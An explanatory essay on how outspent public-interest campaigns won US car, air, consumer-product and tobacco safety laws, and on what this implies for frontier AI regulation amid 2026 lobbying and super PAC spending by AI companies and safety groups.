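# How outspent public-interest movements won technology safety regulation, and what this implies for frontier AI

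## Why small groups usually lose, and four cases in which they won

Public-interest groups seek benefits for the general public rather than mainly for their own members. Between 1965 and 2009, American public-interest groups campaigned for federal rules on cars, air pollution, consumer products and cigarettes. The industries opposing them could spend far more on lobbying, election campaigns and advertising, but the groups still won binding rules.

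Campaigners who want binding rules on the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are now in a similar position. How much they can learn from the older victories depends on what caused them. According to a well-known argument, groups like these should rarely win.

### The collective action problem

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that members of a large group usually will not act together to further a shared interest, even if they are all rational, agree with the goal and would gain from reaching it. The exceptions are groups in which somebody can compel members to contribute or offer a separate reward to those who do.

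Suppose a safety rule would be worth $5 to each of 200 million people and would cost each of four manufacturers $200 million. The benefits would total $1 billion and the costs $800 million, so the country as a whole would gain $200 million.

One of the four firms, with $200 million at stake, can spend $1 million on lobbyists and expect to come out ahead if the money lowers the rule's chance of passing by more than half a percentage point. Its lobbying also helps the other three, so each firm is somewhat tempted to let the others pay. But four firms can meet in one room, see who is paying and negotiate how to split the cost.

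A citizen has $5 at stake. Giving $1 to a campaign for the rule makes financial sense only if that dollar raises the chance of passage by more than 20 percentage points, which no single dollar will do. And if other people win the rule, the citizen gets the $5 anyway. So the citizen keeps the dollar, and everyone else has the same reason to do so. If they had all given $1, the campaign would have had $200 million, and each of them would still have been $4 better off once the rule passed.

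This is a free rider problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives three conditions: what each member receives depends mainly on what others contribute, each member is likely to lose more by contributing than they gain, and one member's choice has little effect on the choices of others. All three hold for the citizen but not for the firms, because each firm has enough at stake to act alone and can influence the others.

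Consumers fit the prediction well. Olson (2008) pointed out in *collective action*, an encyclopedia article, that no major country has an organisation working mainly for consumers to which most of them belong. Industries fit it too. Olson cited an earlier count of 421 trade associations in American metal products, of which 153 had fewer than 20 members. Business as a whole, however, is a large group with the usual difficulties, and Olson noted that its general associations often failed to stop laws they opposed. In his account, the advantage belongs to a single industry on a question that matters specially to it. Car safety was such a question, so on Olson's reasoning the campaigners of 1966 had chosen an unfavourable issue.

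Olson saw some of the gaps in his argument. Voting takes so little effort that many people disregard the effort, which is why millions who never give a party money or time still vote. Unorganised voters can therefore punish a politician easily, provided somebody tells them whom to punish. Olson also conceded that his theory did little to explain committed people who work for a cause without expecting a material return.

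Such people were more common than the theory suggested. The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that many people join groups for what he called purposive incentives, the satisfaction of serving a goal they think important. In *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics* (1998), the political scientist R. Shep Melnick used this idea to explain why American environmental groups had survived even though Olson's followers expected them to be nearly impossible to organise. The Sierra Club, one of the oldest, grew from 180,000 members in 1980 to about 553,000 a decade later, which was still only about one American in 450. Olson was right that nearly everybody stays out, but the few who join can still achieve something.

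### Wilson's four types of politics

Wilson also asked what kind of political contest a policy produces. He sorted policies into four types by whether their costs and their benefits fall on a few people or on many. He introduced the scheme in 1973 and developed it in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), a book of case studies of government agencies. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong 1982), a review of the book, gives Wilson's names for the four types.

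| | Many people benefit | A few benefit |
|---|---|---|
| **Many people pay** | Majoritarian politics, such as the creation of Social Security in 1935 | Client politics, such as price supports for sugar growers |
| **A few pay** | Entrepreneurial politics, such as car safety rules | Interest group politics, such as disputes between employers and unions over labour law |

Safety regulation usually belongs in the entrepreneurial category because a few manufacturers pay for it and the general public benefits. The category is named after the policy entrepreneur, a person who invests time, skill and reputation in getting a particular policy adopted. Someone has to do this because the beneficiaries will not organise themselves. Wilson cited car safety legislation as an example that passed over the objections of well-organised business groups, according to *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*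 (Gustavsson, 1980).

He also expected supporters in these contests to build their case around an evil, if possible one they can blame on a named company or industry. They have little reason to compromise, because a compromise would spoil the moral appeal that brought them support. As a result, the needs of the campaign shape the law as much as any analysis of the problem does.

Peter Schuck, a legal scholar whose objection DeLong reports, asked how Wilson's scheme applies in the common situation where nobody knows how the costs and benefits will fall. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, in The Political Analyst's Toolkit, a teaching text, argues that politics helps decide who bears the costs and who benefits, so the distribution cannot simply explain the politics. It instead sorts issues by whether each side has an effective organisation. Under this version, a campaign can move out of the entrepreneurial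 category by organising its supporters, which is why the text classes most environmental policy today as interest group politics. It also says that a policy usually can't be enacted while only its opponents have an organisation.

Yet for a time, small groups won fairly often. Contemporary Thinkers' *An Introduction to the Work of James Q. Wilson* calls entrepreneurial politics an unexpectedly powerful force in the United States between 1966 and 1994.

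### The four cases

The National Safety Council estimated that car accidents killed 49,000 Americans in 1965. In 1966, after a scandal over General Motors' investigation of its critic Ralph Nader, Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which required federal safety standards for all new vehicles. The Senate passed its bill 76 to 0 on 24 June, and the House followed 371 to 0 on 17 August, according to the Association of Centers for the Study of Congress. President Lyndon Johnson signed the law on 9 September.

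The Clean Air Act of 1970, passed in the year of the first Earth Day, required a 90% cut in emissions from new cars. The House passed its bill in June with one member voting against, and the Senate passed a stronger one by 73 to 0 on 22 September. President Richard Nixon signed the final version on 31 December.

The Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 created a federal commission that could set standards for household products and ban dangerous ones. The Senate passed its version in June by 69 votes to 10. The House passed its own in September by more than six to one, and Nixon signed the act on 27 October.

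Tobacco control took 45 years. In January 1964 the Surgeon General, the federal government's chief public health spokesman, published a report linking smoking to lung cancer. Congress required warning labels in 1965 and banned cigarette advertising on radio and television in 1970. In November 1998 the largest manufacturers reached a settlement with 46 states. The Food and Drug Administration gained authority over tobacco products only in 2009, through the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act. The Senate passed the Act by 79 to 17 on 11 June, the House passed it by 307 to 97 the next day, and President Barack Obama signed it on 22 June.

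The lopsided vote totals understate how hard the industries fought. In 1966 the car makers opposed mandatory standards while the bill was in committee and lost there, and by the final vote no senator wanted to be on record against safer cars.

### Frontier AI and why the comparison is useful

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths or the loss of human control over AI systems. Advocates most want governments to regulate the dangers that a model could help somebody make a biological or chemical weapon, that it could carry out or assist attacks on essential computer systems, and that a very capable system could act against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop. Other disputes about AI, over copyright, jobs or the electricity that data centres use, have different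 winners and losers and would need separate treatment.

Rules against catastrophic risk look like entrepreneurial politics. The costs of testing, security and delay would fall first on a handful of developers, while the protection would go to everyone, which is the main reason for the comparison with cars and cigarettes. The fit is imperfect, and Schuck's objection has some force. If strict rules also held back useful products, the public would bear part of the burden, and the politics might become more majoritarian. Car makers could also pass on costs by raising prices, but the outcome seems to have depended on whom voters expected to pay. Melnick observes that environmental campaigners did best when they could promise benefits to millions and say that an unpopular industry would bear most of the cost.

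A larger difference is that the older campaigns could point to people who had already died. The Political Analyst's Toolkit remarks that future victims of gun violence make a poor political group because they do not yet know who they are, and the same is true of future victims of an AI catastrophe. The Toolkit's other example of a danger without identifiable victims is an asteroid strike, but nobody lobbies against asteroid defence, whereas frontier AI rules face opponents as concentrated as the car makers were.

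The size of the danger only partly makes up for this. Olson allowed that if people believed a goal would bring incalculably large benefits, even a member of a huge group might rationally contribute to it. He had utopias in mind, but the same reasoning applies to preventing disasters. If the rule in the earlier example were worth $10,000 to each person instead of $5, a $10 donation would pay for itself by raising the chance of passage by a tenth of a percentage point. That is a much smaller effect than the donation needed before, but still well beyond what one small donor among 200 million can achieve.

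Wilson thought that organised groups could rarely bring about a major new policy unaided. According to Gustavsson, Wilson believed they needed dramatic events, exceptional leadership, new political elites and ideas that spread through the mass media. Accounts of the four victories suggest seven conditions that are more specific than these.

- Scandal draws attention to a subject that most people ignore. Pepper Culpepper and Taeku Lee, whose book *Billionaire Backlash* is the subject of an article in Prospect, argue that it can turn "latent opinion" into outrage and briefly make it embarrassing for legislators to side with lobbyists. The Niskanen Center's *can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy*, an interview with the pair, describes the record of scandals in changing policy as mixed, especially in the United States.
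- Public opinion gives politicians a reason to act, above all when rivals are competing for the same voters.
- Policy entrepreneurs tell the public whom to blame. Nader's method, in an account that Melnick quotes, was to label votes in Congress as for or against the consumer, which spared him the nearly impossible task of organising consumers.
- Lawsuits can force companies to hand over documents, and a victory in court can put a question before Congress that it would otherwise have left alone.
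- State laws can change what an industry wants, since a firm that sells in many states may prefer one national rule to fifty different ones.
- Splits within an industry supply allies. If a rule raises prices by more than it raises a particular firm's costs, that firm makes money from it.
- Funding from foundations or other large donors gets round the free rider problem, because a few big gifts can do the work of a million small ones that never arrive.

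It will be hard to tell which of these conditions mattered, because all four campaigns succeeded, and a condition they shared may have been just as common among campaigns that failed. Three of the four laws also date from a span of just over six years, while the decisive federal tobacco law came much later. Melnick attributes much of the environmentalists' success to changes in the earlier period that they mostly did not cause: more independent congressional subcommittees, more assertive courts, a more adversarial press, and long spells in which one party held the White House and the other Congress.

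## How large the spending gaps were, and how well money predicts who wins

"Outspent" can refer to at least four things: total wealth, lobbying, campaign spending and advertising. An industry's wealth is what its companies own and earn. Lobbying money pays people to press officials for particular decisions. Campaign spending supports candidates, parties and ballot measures. Much of it goes on advertising, which companies can also buy outside elections.

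An industry's revenue, lobbying, political contributions and ballot-measure spending can differ enormously, even in one state. Tobacco was a $45 billion-a-year business in 1994, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Industry Power May Go Up in Smoke, Foes Say*. *Tobacco Industry Influence and Income on Decline in California*, a news release from the University of California, San Francisco, reports that in 1997 and 1998 the industry spent $3.4 million on lobbying in California, gave $848,635 to the state's politicians and parties, and spent $29.4 million trying to defeat a single ballot measure. The industry's wealth alone would not have shown which political fights it would pay for.

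### The car makers in 1966

In 1966, Detroit's four big carmakers were far wealthier than their critics, but they had little presence in Washington. They opposed mandatory standards in committee without much of the lobbying operation that a large industry would use today. Their poor strategy contributed about as much to the safety law as the consumer movement did. Modern figures on federal lobbying come from disclosures required by a 1995 law, so there is no comparable spending ratio for 1966 or for the Clean Air Act of 1970, but the gap in lobbying was probably much smaller than the gap in wealth.

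The campaigners' 1966 victory over the car makers is a weaker precedent than it first appears, because the industry was rich but had put little of its wealth into politics. American business greatly expanded its Washington operations during the 1970s. AI companies and their investors, by contrast with the car makers, already fund super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

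### Tobacco on the ballot in California

Ballot measures allow a better test, since campaigns on both sides must disclose their finances. California lets citizens put a proposed law to a popular vote if they collect enough signatures. The tobacco industry outspent its opponents in all eight of the contests below and won four of them.

| Measure | Proposal | Industry spending | Opponents' spending | Ratio | Winner |
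|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prop 5, 1978 | Separate smoking areas | $6.4m | $0.6m | 10 to 1 | Industry, 54–46 |
| Prop 10, 1980 | Separate smoking areas | $2.7m | $0.7m | 4 to 1 | Industry, 54–46 |
| Prop 99, 1988 | Tax of 25 cents a pack | $21.4m | $1.6m | 13 to 1 | Health groups, 58–42 |
| Prop 188, 1994 | Weaker smoking rules, proposed by the industry | $18m | About $1m | 18 to 1 | Health groups, with over 70% |
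| Prop 10, 1998 | Tax of 50 cents a pack | $29.4m | $7m | 4 to 1 | Health groups, 50.5–49.5 |
| Prop 86, 2006 | Tax of $2.60 a pack | $66.3m | $16.2m | 4 to 1 | Industry, 52–48 |
| Prop 29, 2012 | Tax of $1 a pack | $47m | $12m | 4 to 1 | Industry, 50.2–49.8 |
| Prop 56, 2016 | Tax of $2 a pack | $71m | $35.5m | 2 to 1 | Health groups, 63–37 in an early count |

The sums are not adjusted for inflation, and sources differ on some of them. The $21.4 million for Proposition 99 comes from *Tobacco Industry Media Efforts to Defeat State Tobacco Control Ballot Initiatives*, a chapter in a National Cancer Institute monograph, but the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Tax Approved but Disputed AIDS Plan Fails* put the industry's media campaign at $18 million. For Proposition 86, the San Jose Mercury News' *Measures opposed by special interest defeated* reported that opponents raised $84.7 million and supporters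 $17.6 million, a ratio closer to five to one.

The spending ratio is a poor guide to who wins. The industry lost the two most lopsided contests, where it outspent its opponents 13 to 1 and 18 to 1. In the four contests where it spent about four times as much as its opponents, they received between 46% and 50.5% of the vote.

But polls taken during the campaigns suggest that the money had a large effect. Support for the 1978 measure fell from 68% in early polls to 46% of the vote, and support for the 1980 measure fell from 72% to 46%. Dreier reported for the Associated Press that the tobacco companies' advertising cut support for Proposition 29 from two-thirds in March 2012 to a dead heat. The measure failed by about 24,000 votes out of more than five million. Some of each decline might have happened anyway. Bruce Cain, a political scientist, told the San Jose Mercury News that voters don't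 read measures closely and are willing to believe negative information about them. Even so, Proposition 29 would very likely have passed if the companies had stayed out.

*Tobacco War* (Glantz and Balbach, 2000) describes what the tobacco industry's money bought in 1978. Stanton Glantz was one of the campaigners. The industry's pollster asked Californians how they would vote if the law cost taxpayers various amounts. Support was 71% at $500,000, 54% at $5 million and 41% at $20 million. The industry then hired consultants, who estimated the cost at $43 million, including $19.7 million for No Smoking signs. Their method used the square root of the area of state offices, which was 207.2 million square feet, but they wrote down 14.4 million instead of 14.4 thousand. Calculated correctly, the signs would have cost $19,700. Campaigners held press conferences about the mistake, but few reporters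 understood it, and the industry was soon running a radio advertisement that ridiculed the lower figure. The campaigners had a tenth of the industry's money and could not get the correction to most voters.

Heavy spending can also backfire. Mervyn Field, who ran the California Poll, thought that the tobacco industry's spending had become an issue late in the 1978 campaign, and that spending another couple of million dollars might have made it lose. By 1983, when San Francisco voted on its workplace smoking law, anti-smoking groups were encouraging this reaction on purpose. They pressed broadcasters to state on air that the tobacco industry had funded the advertisements against the law. Voters kept the law, and the industry's consultants later conceded that the groups' tactic had made its spending conspicuous. In 1994 Proposition 188 led in early polls, but its support collapsed as voters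 learned that tobacco companies were paying for it.

The San Francisco campaigners also benefited from federal rules that then required broadcasters to present both sides of controversial issues. Whenever the industry bought airtime, its opponents could ask for free airtime to respond, so the gap in advertising budgets overstated the gap in how much voters heard from each side. Regulators dropped the requirement in 1987, and campaigners today have no such right.

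### Whether campaigners need equal money or just enough

Health advocates tend to think they need enough money to reach voters, even if the industry has more. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Tobacco company cash crushes tax increases* (2017) offers some support for this. In 2016, supporters of a tobacco tax in North Dakota raised $21,691 against their opponents' $3.6 million, and lost. Supporters in Colorado raised $2.5 million against $18.2 million, and also lost. In California on the same day, supporters won with $35.5 million, which was enough to make their case across an expensive state even though the industry had twice as much. Michael Siegel, a public health professor, told Pew that health groups win when they have organisation, a careful message and a moderate amount of money.

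A moderate amount of money isn't always enough. A 2006 measure to tax California's oil producers lost with 45% of the vote. One donor alone gave $49.6 million to support it, against about $100 million from its opponents. The ratio was similar for the tobacco tax that passed in 2016, but the oil companies could tell drivers that they would pay more for petrol. Tobacco taxes fall on a minority, and most voters already know that smoking is harmful.

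The tobacco record across all states looks better for campaigners. The National Cancer Institute chapter counts 42 state measures between 1988 and 2006. Voters passed 28 that tobacco control advocates supported and rejected four that the industry sponsored, so advocates won 32, or 76%. But the industry did not seriously contest every measure, so the chapter goes too far in concluding that the industry's media campaigns are generally ineffective. In Montana and Colorado in 2004, the industry saw how popular the proposed taxes were and spent only about $100,000 in each state, less than the health groups did. It fought harder in Missouri in 2006, and the health groups lost by two points despite outspending it by $6.7 million to $5.3 million. Advocates also choose where and when to propose a measure, and presumably avoid states where they expect to lose.

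Ballot measure results may also overstate campaigners' chances in a legislature. Glantz and Balbach argue that the tobacco industry has less power in public arenas than in private negotiations. Californian campaigners turned to the ballot in 1978 because their bill had died in a legislative committee. The four federal laws that campaigners won between 1966 and 2009 all had to pass Congress, where voters do not decide directly and more of the money goes to lobbying.

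### Money and lobbying in Congress

The most thorough evidence on federal lobbying comes from *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009). The researchers drew organisations at random from lobbying reports, giving more weight to the most active ones, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last federal issue they had worked on. This produced 98 issues, ranging from trade with China to Medicaid payments for social workers in nursing facilities. Most earlier research had looked at famous fights, which are rarely typical. The team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002, and followed each issue for about four years.

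*Lobbying and Policy Change* grouped everyone who wanted the same outcome into a "side", whether or not they worked together, and found 214 sides. Trade associations spent an average of $1.26 million on lobbying, corporations $1.05 million, and citizens' groups about $178,000. Yet the side that spent more on lobbying got what it wanted on 52% of the issues where the researchers could compare spending, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions won 47%. Resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure, according to the publisher's summary of the book.

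One reason is that rich and poor groups often worked together, which narrowed the gap between sides. When one side had large resources, the other tended to attract them too. Only 19 issues had a lopsided balance of resources, and these come closest to the case of an outspent safety campaign.

- Where the richer side was defending existing policy, it won on six issues out of seven.
- Where the richer side wanted change, it won on five out of twelve.

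Policy changed on 40 of the 98 issues overall, or 41%, so challengers with a large advantage did no better than average. Defenders with a large advantage did better than average, but there were only seven of them. Even if each had just the average chance of success, there would be about a one-in-seven chance that at least six of them would win. In a statistical model using more of the cases, moving from a weak to a strong relative position in resources raised defenders' chances of success after two years from 76% to 94%, and challengers' from 17% to 32%.

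Campaigners for new safety rules are usually trying to change existing policy against rich opponents who defend it, so the 52% figure overstates their chances. When an industry wants a new law, as tobacco companies did with Proposition 188, the campaigners have the advantage of defending existing policy.

Other results are more hopeful. On 16 issues, business interests with no other allies faced citizens' groups allied with unions or professional associations, and business won only nine. The president's position mattered more than money. Defenders of existing policy had an 88% chance of keeping it for two years if the administration was not pushing for change, and a 29% chance if it was. Amy McKay (2013), using a large survey of lobbyists, also found that wealthier groups were not necessarily more successful. Lobbyists did better if they had more government experience and lobbied more parts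 of government. Money can help buy both, but a small group might manage with one well-connected person.

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They examined 1,779 survey questions about federal policy changes proposed between 1981 and 2002, and compared the views of middle-income people, the views of affluent people and the positions of powerful interest groups on each. In a statistical model that included all three, the views of the affluent and the positions of interest groups, especially business groups, helped predict which changes happened. The views of middle-income people had almost no independent effect.

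Critics replied that middle-income and affluent Americans usually want the same things, so average citizens often get their way even if their opinions are not the cause. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, 2017) found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only about a tenth of the questions, and that the affluent won on slightly more than half of those. These findings make American politics look less one-sided, but they do not show that average citizens have much influence of their own.

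Gilens's results on interest groups are compatible with those of Baumgartner and colleagues. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) points out that Gilens measured the positions of leading groups, whereas Baumgartner's team compared the total resources on each side. A few established organisations could have real influence even if the two sides' total resources are roughly equal.

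### Quiet politics

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued that business influence is greatest when an issue has low salience, meaning that the public pays it little attention. Politicians then gain little from learning the details, so they tend to rely on companies' expertise, and lobbyists can settle matters in committees and working groups that the press ignores. If the issue becomes prominent, a politician who sides with an unpopular industry may lose votes, and lobbying cannot easily make up for that.

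The tobacco industry's strength in California's legislature and weakness at the ballot box fit this well. Mark Smith's study of the US Chamber of Commerce, which Baumgartner and colleagues discuss, fits too. Smith found that the Chamber, despite its wealth, largely couldn't get what it wanted. It could take strong positions only on issues that united business, and those issues usually mobilized unions, consumer groups and environmentalists too.

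The evidence from the 98 federal issues is weaker. Policy changed on 19 of the 34 issues with high or very high salience, compared with 21 of the other 64. The researchers tested this difference and could not rule out chance. They also warned that journalists may pay more attention when change already looks likely. The comparison counts any policy change, including changes that business wanted.

If Culpepper is right, public attention can help a safety campaign get a law passed but may not last through the technical decisions that follow. Regulating frontier AI would involve many such decisions, including which tests a model must pass and who may inspect the results. Even voters who care a great deal about AI might never hear about them.

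### Why a weak correlation can mislead

Companies spend most when they feel threatened, which hides the effect of the spending, so their losses don't show that they waste their money. Suppose an industry ignores a measure that starts with 40% support, because it will fail anyway, and spends $30 million against another that starts with 70%. If the first fails and support for the second falls to 51%, the industry will have lost only where it spent money. The spending would look useless even though it had moved 19% of the voters.

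Tobacco executives made this sort of calculation. In a memo that Glantz and Balbach reproduce, Ernest Pepples of the cigarette maker Brown and Williamson estimated that the industry would have lost $5.9 million after tax in the first year if Proposition 5 had passed and each Californian smoker had smoked one cigarette fewer a day. The $6.4 million campaign would therefore pay for itself in about a year, or in six months if smokers had cut down by two cigarettes a day. A company with that much at stake has good reason to spend heavily even on a fight it may well lose.

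Baumgartner and colleagues point out that existing policy reflects earlier lobbying, so a wealthy industry may already have most of what it wants. It can then lose half of the new disputes and remain ahead. Where there are few rules, as with a new technology, an industry may not need earlier victories, because it benefits from delay.

Finally, money can keep a proposal from reaching a vote. According to UCSF (2016), the tobacco industry blocked 34 attempts in California's legislature to raise the cigarette tax before voters approved Proposition 56. A study of ballot measures alone would miss all of them. The federal study included more of these early failures because it covered issues that Congress never took up, but it left out any cause so hopeless or poorly funded that no lobbyist was working on it. The organisations that raised the 98 issues were also richer than the other organisations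 involved in them.

Money can influence politicians even when it doesn't change their votes. One lobbyist told the researchers about a politician who voted as the lobbyist wanted but refused to lead the fight or press colleagues to join him, because he hoped to raise money from business, particularly high-tech companies.

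## Money spent for and against frontier AI rules

Some of the AI industry's political money comes from a developer that wants stricter rules, so the contest is only partly between a rich industry and poor campaigners.

### Lobbying

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia spent a combined $7.5 million or so on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Older technology firms spend more. Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

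In the first half of the year, Google spent about $6.5 million, Microsoft about $5 million, Anthropic $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million, according to Financial Times figures cited in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. The broadest count, from Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026), is $20 million spent from January to March by 11 technology, social media and AI companies and their trade associations.

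The totals cover federal lobbying on every subject, including tax and antitrust, so an unknown share of the money concerns safety rules. They leave out state lobbying and election spending. None of the counts includes a comparable figure for groups working on catastrophic risk, so they can't be used to calculate a spending ratio like those for California's ballot measures. The gap is probably wide, since few nonprofits could afford what Meta spends on lobbying in a quarter.

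Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic, which spent more on lobbying than OpenAI in the first half of 2026, has called for mandatory testing of the most capable models. The developers' total lobbying spending therefore overstates how much they spent against safety rules.

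### The two super PAC networks

Leading the Future, a super PAC network, launched in August 2025. Its lead super PAC passes money to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. The organisers modelled the network on Fairshake, which cryptocurrency companies had used to reward friendly candidates and punish critics. Public First launched a few months later to counter Leading the Future, and it also has one super PAC for each party. Its parent organisation, Public First Action, is a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors.

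| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| **Main aim** | A single federal framework that overrides stricter state laws | Stronger safeguards, with state laws left in place unless federal ones are adequate |
| **Leading figures** | Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, political strategists | Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, former members of Congress |
| **Largest known donors** | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25m each; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25m together | Anthropic, $40m; its chief executive Dario Amodei, $1m |
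| **Money it says it has raised** | Over $140m by April 2026 | Over $80m by June 2026 |
| **Spending on federal candidates** | $37.6m | Over $23m |
| **Super PAC cash at the end of June 2026** | $31.5m in the lead committee | About $2.1m in three committees |

The fundraising claims are hard to check. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported Leading the Future's claim to have raised over $140 million. That figure includes affiliated groups, one of which, the nonprofit Build American AI, does not have to disclose its donors. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of technology writer Molly White's election-spending tracker, lists only $80.8 million raised by the network's super PACs. Public First's claim of $80 million, reported in Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), also far exceeded what its super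 PACs had disclosed.

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026, and many news outlets assumed that the money would pay for campaign advertisements. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed that Anthropic had barred the group from using the money to influence federal elections, which neither organisation had disclosed. Transformer argued that the misunderstanding had made Public First look like a credible match for Leading the Future, when it might be "a paper tiger". Anthropic gave another $20 million in July and said that neither gift could be used to influence the election of any federal, state or local candidate (Anthropic, 2026).

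The restriction matters less than it seems to. A nonprofit like Public First Action cannot make election work its primary activity, which lawyers usually take to mean that election work must stay below half of its total spending. Each Anthropic dollar spent on public education therefore lets the group spend almost another dollar from other donors on elections. The boundary between public education and election work is also vague. Public First Action ran an advertisement saying that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer", which may not count as election work because it didn't tell anyone how to vote.

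People at Anthropic can still pay for campaigns themselves. Amodei gave $1 million directly to the Public First super PAC, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave it more than $2 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. In April, Anthropic also set up a conventional political committee, which can donate to candidates and accept up to $5,000 a year from each employee, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). Public First Action passed a larger sum, nearly $10 million, to its Democratic super PAC between April and June, and voters cannot find out who provided it.

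In federal elections, the safety side at first spent more than the industry side. By late June, super PACs that favoured stronger rules had spent nearly $28 million and those that favoured lighter ones $22 million, according to figures in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). But $19 million of the safety side's money and $8 million of the industry side's went into one New York race. In all other races combined, the industry side spent more, about $14 million to $9 million. It also had far more money left in its super PACs.

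Spending on state elections looks more lopsided. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that Meta's super PACs were prepared to spend $65 million on state candidates in 2026, and that Meta and Google together set up a $10 million committee for California's legislative races. This money may matter more than the better-known spending on Congress, because states have passed most of America's AI rules.

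### The New York primary

The two networks' largest fight was the Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District, in Manhattan, on 23 June 2026. The district is safely Democratic, so the primary winner was almost certain to go to Congress. One candidate was Alex Bores, a state assemblymember who sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law.

Leading the Future spent about $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). White's tracker had put Public First's spending nearer $13 million. Other pro-safety groups brought the total for Bores to about $19 million, more than twice what Leading the Future spent. He still came second to Micah Lasher, a fellow Democrat who won with 39% of the vote.

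Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, also spent $10 million supporting Lasher. With his money added to Leading the Future's, the large outside spending was close to even, at about $19 million for Bores and $18 million for Lasher or against Bores.

Leading the Future could call the result a win because it had attacked the sponsor of a prominent AI safety law and he had lost. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who founded the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians that they can expect to become targets too if they push for regulation without consulting the industry. The signal may work even if the money did not cause the defeat, as long as other politicians suspect it did.

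Safety advocates could call Lasher's victory a win because he had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores. In his victory speech, Lasher told both AI camps that he would not take direction from either. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and credited the backlash with bringing him "within a few thousand votes" of a seat. Public First Action raised $20 million in the ten days up to 30 June, which its organisers attributed to anger at the industry's spending.

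One weakness in Calvin's explanation is that $19 million of friendly advertising must also have made Bores better known. Lasher was the favourite anyway. Nobody can tell how Bores would have done if neither network had spent money, so the race is poor evidence of what money can achieve. It does show that attacking a candidate can attract money to support that candidate, much as San Francisco's anti-smoking groups turned the tobacco industry's spending against it in 1983.

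Neither side got everything it wanted. Leading the Future spent $8 million, but voters in the district still chose a supporter of AI regulation. Kovacevich thought Public First Action had hoped to say it had elected a champion of the cause.

### The November results

AI super PACs spent about $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the election cycle, as Stan reports from White's tracker. Leading the Future spent a little under half of that. It became much more cautious after the primaries, spending about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. A few days before the vote, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

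The biggest exception was the Senate race in South Carolina. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham, but she lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". In North Carolina, Leading the Future spent $509,000 helping Laurie Buckhout in a Republican primary. Guardrails Alliance, a new super PAC that wants stronger AI rules, then spent $612,000 against her in the general election, which she lost.

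Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but its own record was mixed. It spent $600,000 opposing Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman in Colorado who lost his seat. It also spent $960,000 helping Rhett Marques win a Republican primary in Alabama, but he lost in November, according to White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. Most Republicans backed by either AI camp in the closest races lost. Democrats won control of Congress in the same election, so many of these candidates might have lost whoever paid for their advertisements.

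Outside observers mostly judged the industry's campaign a failure. Chow (2026) wrote in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that pro-AI super PACs struggled to turn spending into victories. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group founded by Ralph Nader, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centres. Even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

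White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, argues that such networks have high win rates because they choose to back candidates who will win anyway. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. White's totals combine AI money with a larger amount from cryptocurrency companies, including $64 million spent on one Senate race in Ohio, so they are weaker evidence about the AI networks alone.

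Spending on safe seats may still buy influence. Leading the Future's spokesperson, Jesse Hunt, told Axios in the summer that the network was building "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". A member of Congress who would have won anyway may return a donor's calls or decide against sponsoring a bill the donor dislikes. Election results can't measure this influence. The network also finished the cycle with just over $20 million in the bank, which may be enough to worry politicians planning their next campaigns.

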